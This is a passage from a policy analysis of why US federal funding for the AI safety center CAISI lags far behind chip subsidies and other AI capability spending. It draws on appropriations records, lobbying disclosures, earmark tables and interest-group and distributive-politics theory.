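At the same meeting, according to the House Science Committee's record, members expanded the center's duties by approving amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how AI systems reach their outputs, and tracking the use of AI to conduct AI research. Obernolte withdrew a separate amendment that would have let the center hire enough technical experts for its work. The committee voted 29 to 0 for the bill, but it is easier to agree on a center's duties than on its budget, because new duties don't take money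 from other programs.

Withdrawing the amendment probably cost CAISI little money in the short run, because the appropriations subcommittee would still have had to fit any funding under its ceiling. Congress has also funded CAISI for three years without the authorization that H.R. 9363 would provide.

The bill would still give CAISI a basis in statute, which would make the center harder for a later administration to close. It would also give supporters an official figure to cite when they ask appropriators for money. But a low figure could work against them, since a subcommittee could point to $20 million as the amount the expert committee thought sufficient.

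The substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) would also allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency of the department, and to recommend how much money it should have. A separate agency might get its own line in the appropriations law and would no longer compete directly with NIST's laboratories. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

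### The December 11 deadline

On December 7, four days before the stopgap law was due to expire, Congress had no agreed plan for avoiding a shutdown. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing a package that would fund the government into early 2027 and include the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. The hardest negotiations were over money for military action against Iran and for rebuilding the Pentagon's munitions supply, neither of which involves CAISI.

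Trapnell reported that the White House has suggested another stopgap through March 31, while some Democrats prefer one ending in February. By March 31, the fiscal year will be half over, and CAISI would have received about $5 million at its current rate. Even if Congress then granted the full $27 million, the center would have only six months left in the fiscal year to fill its 34 new positions. NIST could probably carry leftover money into the next year, as it did in FY2025, but the tests would still happen later than planned.

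Congress could avoid this by writing an exception for CAISI into the stopgap. The White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants, and Trapnell describes requests for defense, the Golden Dome missile defense project, fighting wildfires and unspecified "other priorities." If Congress instead runs the government on stopgaps for the whole year, as it did in FY2025, CAISI will get about $10 million for a fourth year, even if nobody argues against AI safety.

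### How the chip tax credit avoids the yearly vote

Congress created the chip investment tax credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, an ordinary bill that passed the Senate 64 to 33 with votes from both parties. The credit originally covered 25% of what a company spent on a qualifying factory that makes chips or chipmaking equipment. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as a direct payment.

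In 2025 Republicans raised the rate through reconciliation. An early Senate draft set it at 30%, and the final law set it at 35% for property placed in service after 2025. The Senate passed that law 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Ending debate on an annual appropriations bill would have required 60 votes.

The increase from 25% to 35% gives a company that invests $10 billion in a qualifying factory an extra $1 billion. CAISI would take 100 years to receive that much at its current rate. Senators added the last five percentage points, which account for $500 million of the extra $1 billion, between the draft and the final law.

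Congress's official estimate in 2022 put the cost of the original credit at about $24 billion over ten years. At a rate of 25%, that implies roughly $96 billion of qualifying investment. The actual cost could be much higher, because there is no limit on the total. In March 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC alone announced plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona, although not all of that will qualify. As with the factory grants, only part of the cost belongs in a count of AI spending.

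A company that meets the conditions claims the credit on its tax return, and the government has to honor the claim whether or not Congress has passed that year's spending bills. Under the 2025 version of the law, construction must begin by the end of 2026 to qualify. But a company that starts on time can claim the credit when the factory opens, so the Treasury will keep paying for years after the deadline.

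A legislator who wanted to cut the credit would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and would face companies that had already planned factories around it. Cutting CAISI's budget is much easier, since a few appropriators could lower a figure in a committee report. Raising that budget is harder, because CAISI's supporters have to win the money again every year.

The difference in budget routes doesn't fully explain the difference in funding. Legislators chose to put chip subsidies in the tax code, and they could give a safety program several years of funding in a reconciliation law, as they did for AI in nuclear security. Their choice of route depends partly on how much they want to spend, but it also affects funding in later years, when nobody is paying much attention.

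### The AI office that House appropriators left unfunded

House appropriators left the Energy Department's proposed AI and quantum office out of their bill. If Congress simply favored capability, the request should have been easy to grant. The president wanted the office, and both parties regularly say that the United States must lead in AI. The $1.2 billion was to come from unspent infrastructure money, so it would not have counted against the Energy and Water subcommittee's spending ceiling in the normal way.

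The $1.2 billion was the largest single increase for civilian AI in the FY2027 request. The same committee proposed raising CAISI's maximum by half. CAISI would get up to 56% of what the administration requested for it, and the new office would get nothing.

The committee may have objected to the source of the money more than to its purpose. Congress had provided the infrastructure funds for other projects, so members who had supported those projects had a reason to resist the transfer. Some members may also have doubted that the department needed a new office when its Office of Science already runs supercomputers. The committee's extra $125 million for the Office of Science, partly meant for AI, suggests it was willing to fund AI research but preferred to do so through an organization it already knew.

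A preference for established programs would explain some other decisions. The House committee kept all $175 million in funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small manufacturers, although the administration wanted to end it. But the committee also proposed deep cuts to NSF and NIST's laboratories, which are much older than CAISI, so being established is not enough to protect a program.

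The Energy Department decision is also limited evidence about Congress as a whole. It came from one committee in one chamber, the bill is not yet law, and a final agreement could still fund the office. Many of the same House members had supported capability spending through a different route a year earlier, when they voted for a reconciliation law with $265 million for AI at the Energy Department and a larger tax credit for chip factories.

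The House committee's choices for FY2027 would narrow the gap between capability and safety spending, but most of it would remain because the two start from such different budgets. An increase of $125 million is only 1.5% for the Office of Science, while an increase of $5 million is 50% for CAISI. Even if no committee member preferred capability to safety this year, giving each program roughly what it had last year would keep capability spending far ahead.

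## Identifying who gains from each kind of spending and how they organize

Giving each program about what it had last year preserves the funding gap but doesn't explain how it arose. Interest-group theory attributes the gap to who gains from each kind of spending and how easily they can organize.

### Olson's argument about small and large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group will usually fail to act even if every member is rational, would gain from acting and agrees on what to do. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would work together to advance it.

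Olson's argument concerns benefits that go to everyone in a group or to no one, such as a tax cut for an industry. A member who contributes nothing to the campaign still gets the tax cut, and in a large group, one member's contribution is too small to change the outcome. Each member therefore does better by letting the others pay, and when they all do this, nobody pays. A group can get around the problem by compelling people to contribute, as some unions do, or by offering contributors something that others can't have, such as cheap insurance. Olson thought most large lobbies survive this way, with people joining for the services and the lobbying as a by-product.

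Small groups are different because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. If V is the campaign's value to the group, F is one member's share of that value and C is the cost, the member will pay for it alone when

F × V > C

Suppose Congress is considering a $10 billion subsidy for an industry, and a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of passage by 10 percentage points. The campaign would raise the industry's expected subsidy by $1 billion (10% of $10 billion), so any firm that expects to receive more than 2% of the subsidy would profit on average from paying the full $20 million itself. A firm that expects to receive 20% would gain an average of $200 million before subtracting the campaign's cost.

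Spread over roughly 160 million income tax returns, the subsidy costs $62.50 per return. A $20 million campaign against it, if equally effective, would save taxpayers $1 billion on average and cost 12.5 cents per return, which is a very good deal for taxpayers as a group. But a taxpayer who contributes 12.5 cents pays for only one part in 160 million of the campaign, and the resulting change in the odds is worth about four millionths of a cent to that taxpayer. Even learning that the subsidy exists would take time worth more than that.

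Olson thought that even small groups lobby less than would benefit them. A firm with a 20% share of its industry will stop lobbying when another dollar brings it only 80 cents, although that dollar would bring the whole industry $4. Firms with tiny shares can contribute nothing and still benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Sociologists have challenged the claim that a group's size is a handicap. *Paradox of Group Size* (Oliver 2014) points out that Black Americans and women have produced much larger movements in the United States than smaller groups such as Armenian Americans. A larger group has more resources and more members who might be willing to contribute, and it doesn't need every member to do so. This matters for AI safety because testing a model for dangers costs no more when the test protects more people. A few thousand committed people could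 in principle pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Olson's argument therefore helps explain why most people do nothing, but it is weaker evidence that nobody will act.

### Wilson's table of costs and benefits

Olson's argument is mainly about who organizes to get a benefit. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), also considered who pays. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated on a few people or organizations or spread thinly over many, which gives four kinds of politics, shown here with an AI example of each.

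| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: copyright rules for AI training | Client politics: chip subsidies |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: safety regulation | Majoritarian politics: safety research grants |

Chip subsidies are a clear case of client politics, because a few manufacturers gain a great deal and each taxpayer loses too little to object. In the fight over AI and copyright, both sides have large stakes and organize. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

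Safety regulation would protect the public at the expense of a few developers. If a testing requirement delayed a major model by two months, its developer could lose a lot of revenue and would have good reason to fight the rule. Wilson thought such laws pass when a skilled advocate, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, gets the public's attention, often after a scandal or disaster.

Safety research grants impose no comparable cost on anyone. The administration's request would give CAISI $17 million more than it has now, or about 11 cents per tax return. Few people organize to have that money spent on testing, and 11 cents is too little to make many organize against it, so such funding meets indifference more than opposition. Consistent with this, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363 at a sum its own leaders considered too low.

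Wilson's examples of majoritarian politics include Social Security, which shows that programs in this category can become very large. But Social Security recipients get a check every month, while the people who benefit from a successful safety test don't notice the benefit.

Safety research doesn't fit its category perfectly. Some of the cost could be concentrated on NIST's other laboratories. The researchers who win grants are a small group with a lot to gain, although NSF's dedicated safety program was worth only about $20 million, which gives them little reason to organize. Developers might also start opposing the research if they come to see testing as a first step toward regulation, since evidence of a danger makes a rule easier to justify.

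### Stigler and Peltzman on what industries want

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it against competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Dickinson uses this to oppose new technology laws, arguing that companies like Google and Facebook would end up shaping them. Concern about corporate influence can therefore be a reason to oppose safety regulation as well as to support it.

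Stigler also thought that most industries would prefer protection from competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that compete for it. Chipmaking is an exception because a leading-edge factory costs well over $10 billion, which few new firms can afford.

Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976. In his model, politicians look for the mix of policies that wins the most support. Even a powerful industry doesn't get everything it wants, because after enough favors for one group, the next favor wins more support if it goes to someone else. The model therefore predicts that safety research will get some money even if chipmakers are much better organized. It is hard to test against CAISI's budget because it doesn't predict whether $10 million or $100 million would win a politician the most support.

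### Who won what in the CHIPS and Science Act

The chip industry had a trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, long before Congress wrote the CHIPS and Science Act. In May 2021, chip companies joined some of their largest customers, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, in the Semiconductors in America Coalition. The coalition asked Congress for $50 billion. In August 2022, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factory grants, and added the chip investment tax credit.

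Most of the grant money went to a few firms. By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department had made these large awards, among others:

| Company | Maximum factory grants |
|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion |
| Micron | $6.2 billion |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.5 billion |

The first four companies could receive about $25 billion, or 65% of the $39 billion. A group with so few large winners is close to Olson's ideal case for collective action.

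Lobbying reports don't divide spending by bill, so we don't know exactly what the firms spent to get the law. But Intel spent less than $10 million a year on all federal lobbying in 2021 and 2022. Even if all of that had gone to the CHIPS Act and raised Intel's chance of a $7.9 billion award by just one percentage point, the expected gain of $79 million would have been about four times what Intel spent over the two years. Intel also had leverage that doesn't appear in lobbying reports. In June 2022, while the bill was stalled in Congress, it postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its Ohio factories.

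The industry was not fully united. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but pay others to make them, so the factory money would mostly help their suppliers and competitors. Some designers reportedly considered opposing the bill in July 2022. They had also asked for a tax credit for chip design, which Congress left out.

Universities also organize through groups such as the Association of American Universities, and they supported the law's science provisions. They won large authorizations, but Congress appropriated much less. For FY2024, the law authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF, and Congress appropriated $9.1 billion. The House bill for FY2027 would provide $7 billion, 37% of the authorized amount.

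The same law also appropriated $11 billion for chip research, so Congress was not simply favoring factories over research. It seems to have funded chip research in the law itself because chipmakers wanted that research and stood to use it. The general science money that universities wanted depended on annual appropriations, as CAISI's budget does, and CAISI has far fewer supporters than university science.

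Even the winners didn't keep everything on the original terms. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for paying out grants the company had already been awarded. The same month, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that was supposed to run much of the chip research, and Natcast lost that role.

The lobbying campaign also benefited from a global chip shortage that had idled car factories, and from many legislators' fear that China could cut off supplies from Taiwan. Congress might well have passed a chip subsidy with less lobbying, though perhaps a smaller one.

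### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Most of today's leading AI companies did not lobby independently for the CHIPS Act, the largest civilian subsidy covered here. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. Nvidia resumed federal lobbying in December 2022, four months after the act became law. These companies' recent lobbying spending therefore can't explain the subsidy.

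That spending has since grown quickly. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* supplies most of the 2025 figures below, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) supplies Amazon's. The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For the second quarter, Amazon's figure comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Meta's from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and the rest from Issue One.

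| Company | 2025 ($ million) | January–March 2026 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.62 | no comparable figure | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | not listed | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | not listed | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | under 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.97 |

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $3.6 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That amount is therefore an upper limit on its 2025 spending.

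The seven companies spent about $23 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $19.68 million for the eight largest defense contractors. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Totals from different organizations often disagree. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted payments to outside lobbying firms separately, though companies normally include them in their own totals. Comparing POGO's third quarter with the table's second quarter would make the increase look like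 70%.

The number of AI lobbyists has also risen steeply. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted the lobbyists whose federal disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. There were 1,332 in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number who mentioned data centers grew from 68 to more than 400. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

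Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other noncorporate clients accounted for the rest.

These counts overstate how much lobbying is about AI. A lobbyist who spent the year on tax law and mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Intuit, which makes tax software, ranks fourth with 51 lobbyists, ahead of Amazon and Google. The figures show how many companies now think AI is worth listing, but not how hard they lobbied on it.

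### Lobbying for money and lobbying about rules

A company can lobby for a subsidy or a contract, or about what the law allows it to do. Only lobbying for money bears directly on the spending gap, and disclosures don't separate the two. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, but a firm that lobbies on several issues doesn't have to report how much it earned from each.

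The subjects that companies list give a rough idea of whether they are lobbying over money or rules. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan. Procurement is about money, copyright is about rules, and the other two could be about either. Anthropic's main subjects also included export controls and AI safety standards, which are mostly about rules, according to Axios. Companies that sell mainly to the government have more reason to lobby for money. Tanglis and O'Grady count 35 AI lobbyists for Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and 16 for Palantir, which won $1 billion in federal contracts in 2025.

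Much of the most visible AI lobbying has been about rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes how lawmakers dropped limits on chip exports from the FY2026 defense bill, which helped Nvidia. It also describes the industry's defeat when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from the Republicans' 2025 reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

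That bill is a useful test of Wilson's table because it contained both kinds of favor. The larger tax credit for chip factories survived, and few people outside the industry noticed it. The ban on state laws would have taken power from governors, state attorneys general and legislators, who noticed immediately and objected. Industry support was enough to win money from taxpayers but not enough to win a rule that organized opponents disliked. (President Trump later pursued a similar goal through an executive order.)

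AI companies, executives and investors also try to influence who gets elected. They have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### How experts described AI companies' influence in 2024

Lobbying reports also miss a lot of influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might achieve regulatory capture, in which policy serves an industry at the public's expense. The experts discussed which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing US policy, and how.

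Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on company money or computing power, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The experts worried most that the United States would end up with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily.

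The study records what experts believed but didn't measure whether any of these methods changed a law. Seventeen interviews are too few to show that agenda-setting is more common than, say, academic capture. The interviews predate the 2025 and 2026 boom in lobbying and election spending, and they concern regulation more than budgets.

Small public grants for safety research can contribute to academic capture, because researchers who want to study the most advanced systems then have to rely on the companies that make them. Those researchers may hesitate to campaign for public money or criticize their sponsors. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for this reason.

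### Evidence that doesn't fit the theory

A large lobbying budget doesn't prove that a company is getting its way. Companies often spend more when they are in trouble, and Meta faced lawsuits and proposed child-safety laws during its record year for lobbying spending. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, and that policy usually didn't change. The book suggests that existing policy already reflects the past victories of powerful groups, so new lobbying often cancels out. If so, that would help explain why chip subsidies persist, but it would also make this year's lobbying totals a poor measure of this year's influence.

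AI companies also disagree about regulation. POGO notes that some favor more oversight, though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

Some AI companies have also supported public money for testing. Anthropic proposed in April 2023 that Congress increase NIST's funding for AI measurement and standards. In October 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the center that is now CAISI. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group with 45 AI lobbyists in 2025, helped organize the letter.

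Companies have selfish reasons to want such a center. Voluntary tests can reassure customers, and a single federal testing program is easier to deal with than 50 state ones. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million, even though a simple version of interest-group theory would predict that a center with rich, organized supporters should do well. The most likely reason is that signing a letter takes very little work, and companies save most of their effort for issues that affect their profits more. Their lobbying reports don't show how much time they spent on CAISI, so it is also possible that they pushed hard and appropriators ignored them.

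Diffuse interests can also win much more than a flat budget for a small center. In 1966 Congress passed a car safety law with no votes against it, although the car industry was rich and well organized. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had drawn attention to the problem, and General Motors hurt its own position by hiring private detectives to investigate him. The law required safety standards and set up a federal agency to carry them out, and funding came with the rules. This was a major success for what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. CAISI's closest equivalent to Nader so far is Representative Jay Obernolte, who withdrew his own proposal for $100 million a year.

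## Checking the jobs and local-benefit argument

Legislators have a reason to favor capability spending even if nobody lobbies them. A chip factory or a new laboratory brings jobs to one district, taxpayers everywhere share the cost, and the local legislator can take the credit. A safety test of an AI model does little for any one district. The standard model in distributive politics, the study of such spending, explains why legislatures fund wasteful local projects, but it can explain a shortage of safety research only with extra assumptions.

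### The law of 1/n

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, gave the argument its usual mathematical form. Suppose a country has n districts that split all taxes equally. A project of size x costs x, and all of its benefit, b(x), goes to the district that hosts it. The project is at its efficient size when one more dollar of cost brings one more dollar of benefit, or b′(x) = 1. But the host district pays only 1/n of each dollar, so it gains from enlarging the project until b′(x) = 1/n. Economists call this result the law of 1/n.

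Take four districts and a project with a benefit of 10√x. An extra dollar then brings 5/√x in benefits.

Efficient size: 5/√x = 1, so x = 25

Size the host district wants: 5/√x = 1/4, so x = 400

At the efficient size, the project costs 25 and brings benefits of 50. At the size the district wants, it costs 400 and brings benefits of only 200, so the country loses 200. The host district still gains 100, because it pays only 100 of the cost. If all four districts build projects of this size, each gets 200 in benefits and pays 400 in taxes. They would all be better off with no projects, but a district that shrinks only its own project makes itself worse off.

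Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, offered an explanation of why legislators vote for projects in other districts when those projects are worth more than they cost. If a bare majority funds only its own projects, each legislator has about an even chance of being left out, paying for other districts' projects and getting nothing. Funding every district's project roughly doubles the average legislator's expected gain and removes that risk. This would help explain why bills full of local projects often pass by large margins.

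The law of 1/n predicts that legislatures with more seats will spend more, because each member's district pays a smaller share of the cost. The evidence for it is mixed. Among the earlier tests listed in *Law of k/n* (2007), three studies of single-chamber legislatures found the expected pattern. Three studies of American states found that spending rose with the size of the upper chamber, but two of them found no relation to the size of the lower chamber, and the third found that spending fell with it. Crowley (2019), in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*, suggests that one reason for the mixed results is that it is harder for a large legislature to assemble a big package of projects. Even the positive findings may be misleading. *Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares* (2009) points out that places where people favor government spending may also be places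 where they favor having more elected officials.

### Why the model doesn't predict too little safety spending

Suppose the same four districts pay for a testing center that makes everyone equally safe. The total benefit is again 10√x, but each district gets a quarter of it, or 2.5√x, and pays a quarter of the cost. An extra dollar of spending brings each district 1.25/√x in benefits and costs it 25 cents.

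Size every district wants: 1.25/√x = 1/4, so x = 25

This is the efficient size because the two errors cancel. Each district ignores three-quarters of both the benefit and the cost. The law of 1/n therefore predicts too much spending on local projects and the right amount on a good that everyone shares equally.

If a quarter of the benefit went to people in other countries, the four districts would want a center of size 14 instead of 25. Such spillovers could partly explain low safety spending, but they have nothing to do with jobs.

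The argument is stronger when the budget is fixed. In the model above, a legislature can fund every project by raising taxes. An appropriations subcommittee works under a spending ceiling, so money for testing has to come from something else. A legislator who cares only about the home district counts the whole benefit of a local project but only 1/435 of the benefit of a good shared equally by all House districts. Even so, the members could all agree to trim their local projects to pay for the shared good, and every district would gain if that good was worth more than what they cut.

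Credit makes that agreement less attractive. David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members of Congress want to persuade voters that they are personally responsible for something good. This works best when the benefit goes to a particular place and the member clearly helped to get it. It is much easier to believe that a senator got a building for the state university than that one of 435 representatives made the whole country safer.

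Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico showed in 2001 how election campaigns can have the same effect. In a simple version of their model, each voter pays $1 in tax. If one candidate promises a public good worth $1.50 to everyone, a rival can win by promising $1.90 in cash to 52% of voters and nothing to the rest, which costs 99 cents per voter. But a public good worth more than $2 to each voter beats any such promise, because the tax can't fund payments that large to a majority. Many advocates think AI testing is worth far more than twice its cost. If voters agreed, the model would predict generous funding, so it explains a shortage only if voters doubt the value of testing or don't know about it.

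In Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman's 2007 model of legislative bargaining, one member proposes how to divide a fixed budget between local projects and a shared good, and needs a majority to agree. If the other members care a lot about the shared good, a modest amount of it can win their votes, and the proposer can spend the rest in their own district. Stronger support for the shared good can therefore lead to less of it. Something similar could have happened to CAISI if its supporters mainly wanted the center to survive and settled for $10 million, but the budget documents don't show how the negotiators bargained.

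There is some direct evidence that legislators bring money to their districts partly because they want to be reelected. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, a study of seven state legislatures, found that legislators brought home less state money when term limits kept them from running again. But the study is about how legislators divide money among districts, so it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to something everyone shares.

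### Local projects at NIST

NIST's FY2026 budget is a good place to look for this behavior because local projects and CAISI appear in the same few pages. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, the negotiators' statement on the bill, provides $405.3 million for earmarks in NIST's research account and $257.9 million for earmarks in its construction account. The total of $663.2 million is 66 times CAISI's maximum of $10 million, and almost two-fifths of the more than $1.7 billion in earmarks that Federal Budget IQ found in the whole bill.

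Most of the construction money went to five projects, none of which would belong to NIST.

| Project | Amount | Senate sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| University of Louisville, Center for Bioscience | $70 million | Mitch McConnell |
| Washington State University, research center | $50 million | Patty Murray |
| University of Maine, health science complex | $45 million | Susan Collins |
| University of Kansas, cancer center | $36 million | Jerry Moran |
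| University of Kentucky, health research building | $35 million | Mitch McConnell |

Collins chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, Murray is its senior Democrat, Moran chairs the subcommittee that writes NIST's bill, and McConnell is a senior member. These four senators sponsored $244 million of the $257.9 million. Such an uneven division looks like a result of the advantage senators get from writing the bill, and Weingast's argument about sharing projects widely doesn't explain it.

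The research account fits his argument better, because its $405.3 million is spread over more than 200 projects. Dozens of House Democrats' projects got exactly $1,031,000 each, which suggests the negotiators used a standard amount. Several House Republicans, whose party held the majority, got $4.2 million for a single project.

The sponsors wanted people to know about the money. *Senator McConnell Secures More than $540 Million for Kentucky Priorities*, from McConnell's office, calls the Louisville grant the largest earmark ever made through NIST's construction account and quotes thanks from the presidents of both Kentucky universities. *Nearly $2 Million for MDI Biological Laboratory Secured by Senator Collins*, from Collins's office, credits her with nearly $1.5 billion for Maine projects since Congress brought earmarks back in 2021. For FY2027, Representative McGarvey's office requested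 computing equipment for the University of Louisville, saying it would "support economic development, improve health outcomes, and advance NIST's core mission."

McConnell doesn't fit a theory about elections well, because he had announced almost a year earlier that he would not run again. He may have cared about his reputation, his party or his state.

The earmarks may not have taken money from CAISI, even though NIST's own research funding fell slightly in FY2026 while they grew. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the research account had $222.8 million in earmarks in FY2024 and none in FY2025. Funding for NIST's own research and for CAISI was the same in both years, so the $222.8 million left the account instead of going to other research. This is only one case, and Congress was running the government on a full-year stopgap at the time, but it suggests that some of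 the earmark money exists because members want earmarks, and that abolishing them wouldn't automatically help CAISI.

CAISI can't receive an earmark because it is part of a federal agency, but universities can, and some received earmarks for related work. Old Dominion University got $1.5 million for a center on trustworthy AI, and Grand Valley State University got $1 million for a consortium on the same subject. Michigan Technological University got $2 million for "safe and secure" AI in manufacturing, and the University of Tulsa got $3 million for "cooperative and secure" AI systems such as robots. Together these projects received $7.5 million, three-quarters of CAISI's maximum. It isn't clear from their titles whether the work is meant to prevent serious harm, so some of it may not count as safety spending. But legislators were evidently willing to fund projects whose titles suggested AI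 safety when the money went to universities in their states.

### A program with a center in every state

Local benefits can also protect a program that isn't an earmark. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the network that advises small manufacturers, has a center in every state and Puerto Rico. For FY2026, NIST (2025) requested $37 million for the account that holds the program, with none of it for the program itself. Congress gave the program $175 million anyway, 17.5 times CAISI's maximum.

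The negotiators also protected the program in ways they didn't protect CAISI. They forbade the Commerce Department to use the money even to plan a reduction in the number of centers, and required at least 85% of the money, or about $3 million per center, to go directly to the centers. The NIST entry in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* gives a figure for this program and doesn't mention CAISI.

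The administration tried again for FY2027. According to the House Science Committee, the administration proposed using leftover money to shut the program down, which would cut 89 NIST positions and leave the centers to support themselves. House appropriators kept the program's full funding.

The local-benefit argument explains this very well, but the program may also work, as its supporters say. Its centers have helped manufacturers since the late 1980s, so members of Congress can ask companies in their own states and districts what they got for the money. CAISI would find it harder to point to a satisfied customer in each state, even if its tests were worth much more.

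### What happened to earlier technology projects

Spending on jobs can crowd out research on the technology those jobs are supposed to advance. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and Banks studied six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They found that large projects became hard to stop once the government was spending heavily on construction and contracts, even when the economic case for them had collapsed.

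The breeder reactor is their best-known example. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which would be valuable if uranium were scarce. The government planned to build a demonstration plant on the Clinch River in Tennessee. Linda R. Cohen, an associate professor of economics at UC Irvine, told the Los Angeles Times that planners had expected fast growth in electricity use, little uranium and a booming reactor industry. By 1975 it was clear that all three expectations were wrong, but the government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years. As the plant's estimated cost grew, officials cut research on breeder reactors to pay for it, so the country ended up with neither a useful reactor nor the knowledge it might have needed to build a better one.

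President Nixon backed the project partly because government-funded jobs could win votes, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rise and Demise*. Congress still ended the project in 1983, so local jobs delayed the decision but didn't prevent it.

The Energy Department's FY2027 request would similarly pay for new supercomputers while cutting the rest of the department's AI funding. But House appropriators left the proposed supercomputer office out of their bill, and legislators who cared only about construction would probably have accepted it.

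An article in The American Prospect warns against generalizing from cases like Clinch River. It accepts that legislators care where projects go, but notes that the National Institutes of Health and DARPA award large research grants with little interference from them. Both agencies have budgets in the billions, so a research program can grow very large without letting legislators choose who gets the money. Such programs may still gain support because universities and medical schools in almost every state expect to win some of it.

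### Jobs at chip factories

Chip factories create jobs, but at a high public cost. When the Commerce Department announced its large CHIPS Act awards in 2024, it estimated how many jobs each set of projects would bring. The last column divides the maximum grant by the number of permanent manufacturing jobs.

| Company | Maximum grants | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Grant per permanent job |
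|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | 20,000 | 10,000 | $790,000 |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | 20,000 | 6,000 | $1.1 million |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | 12,000 | 3,500 | $1.3 million |

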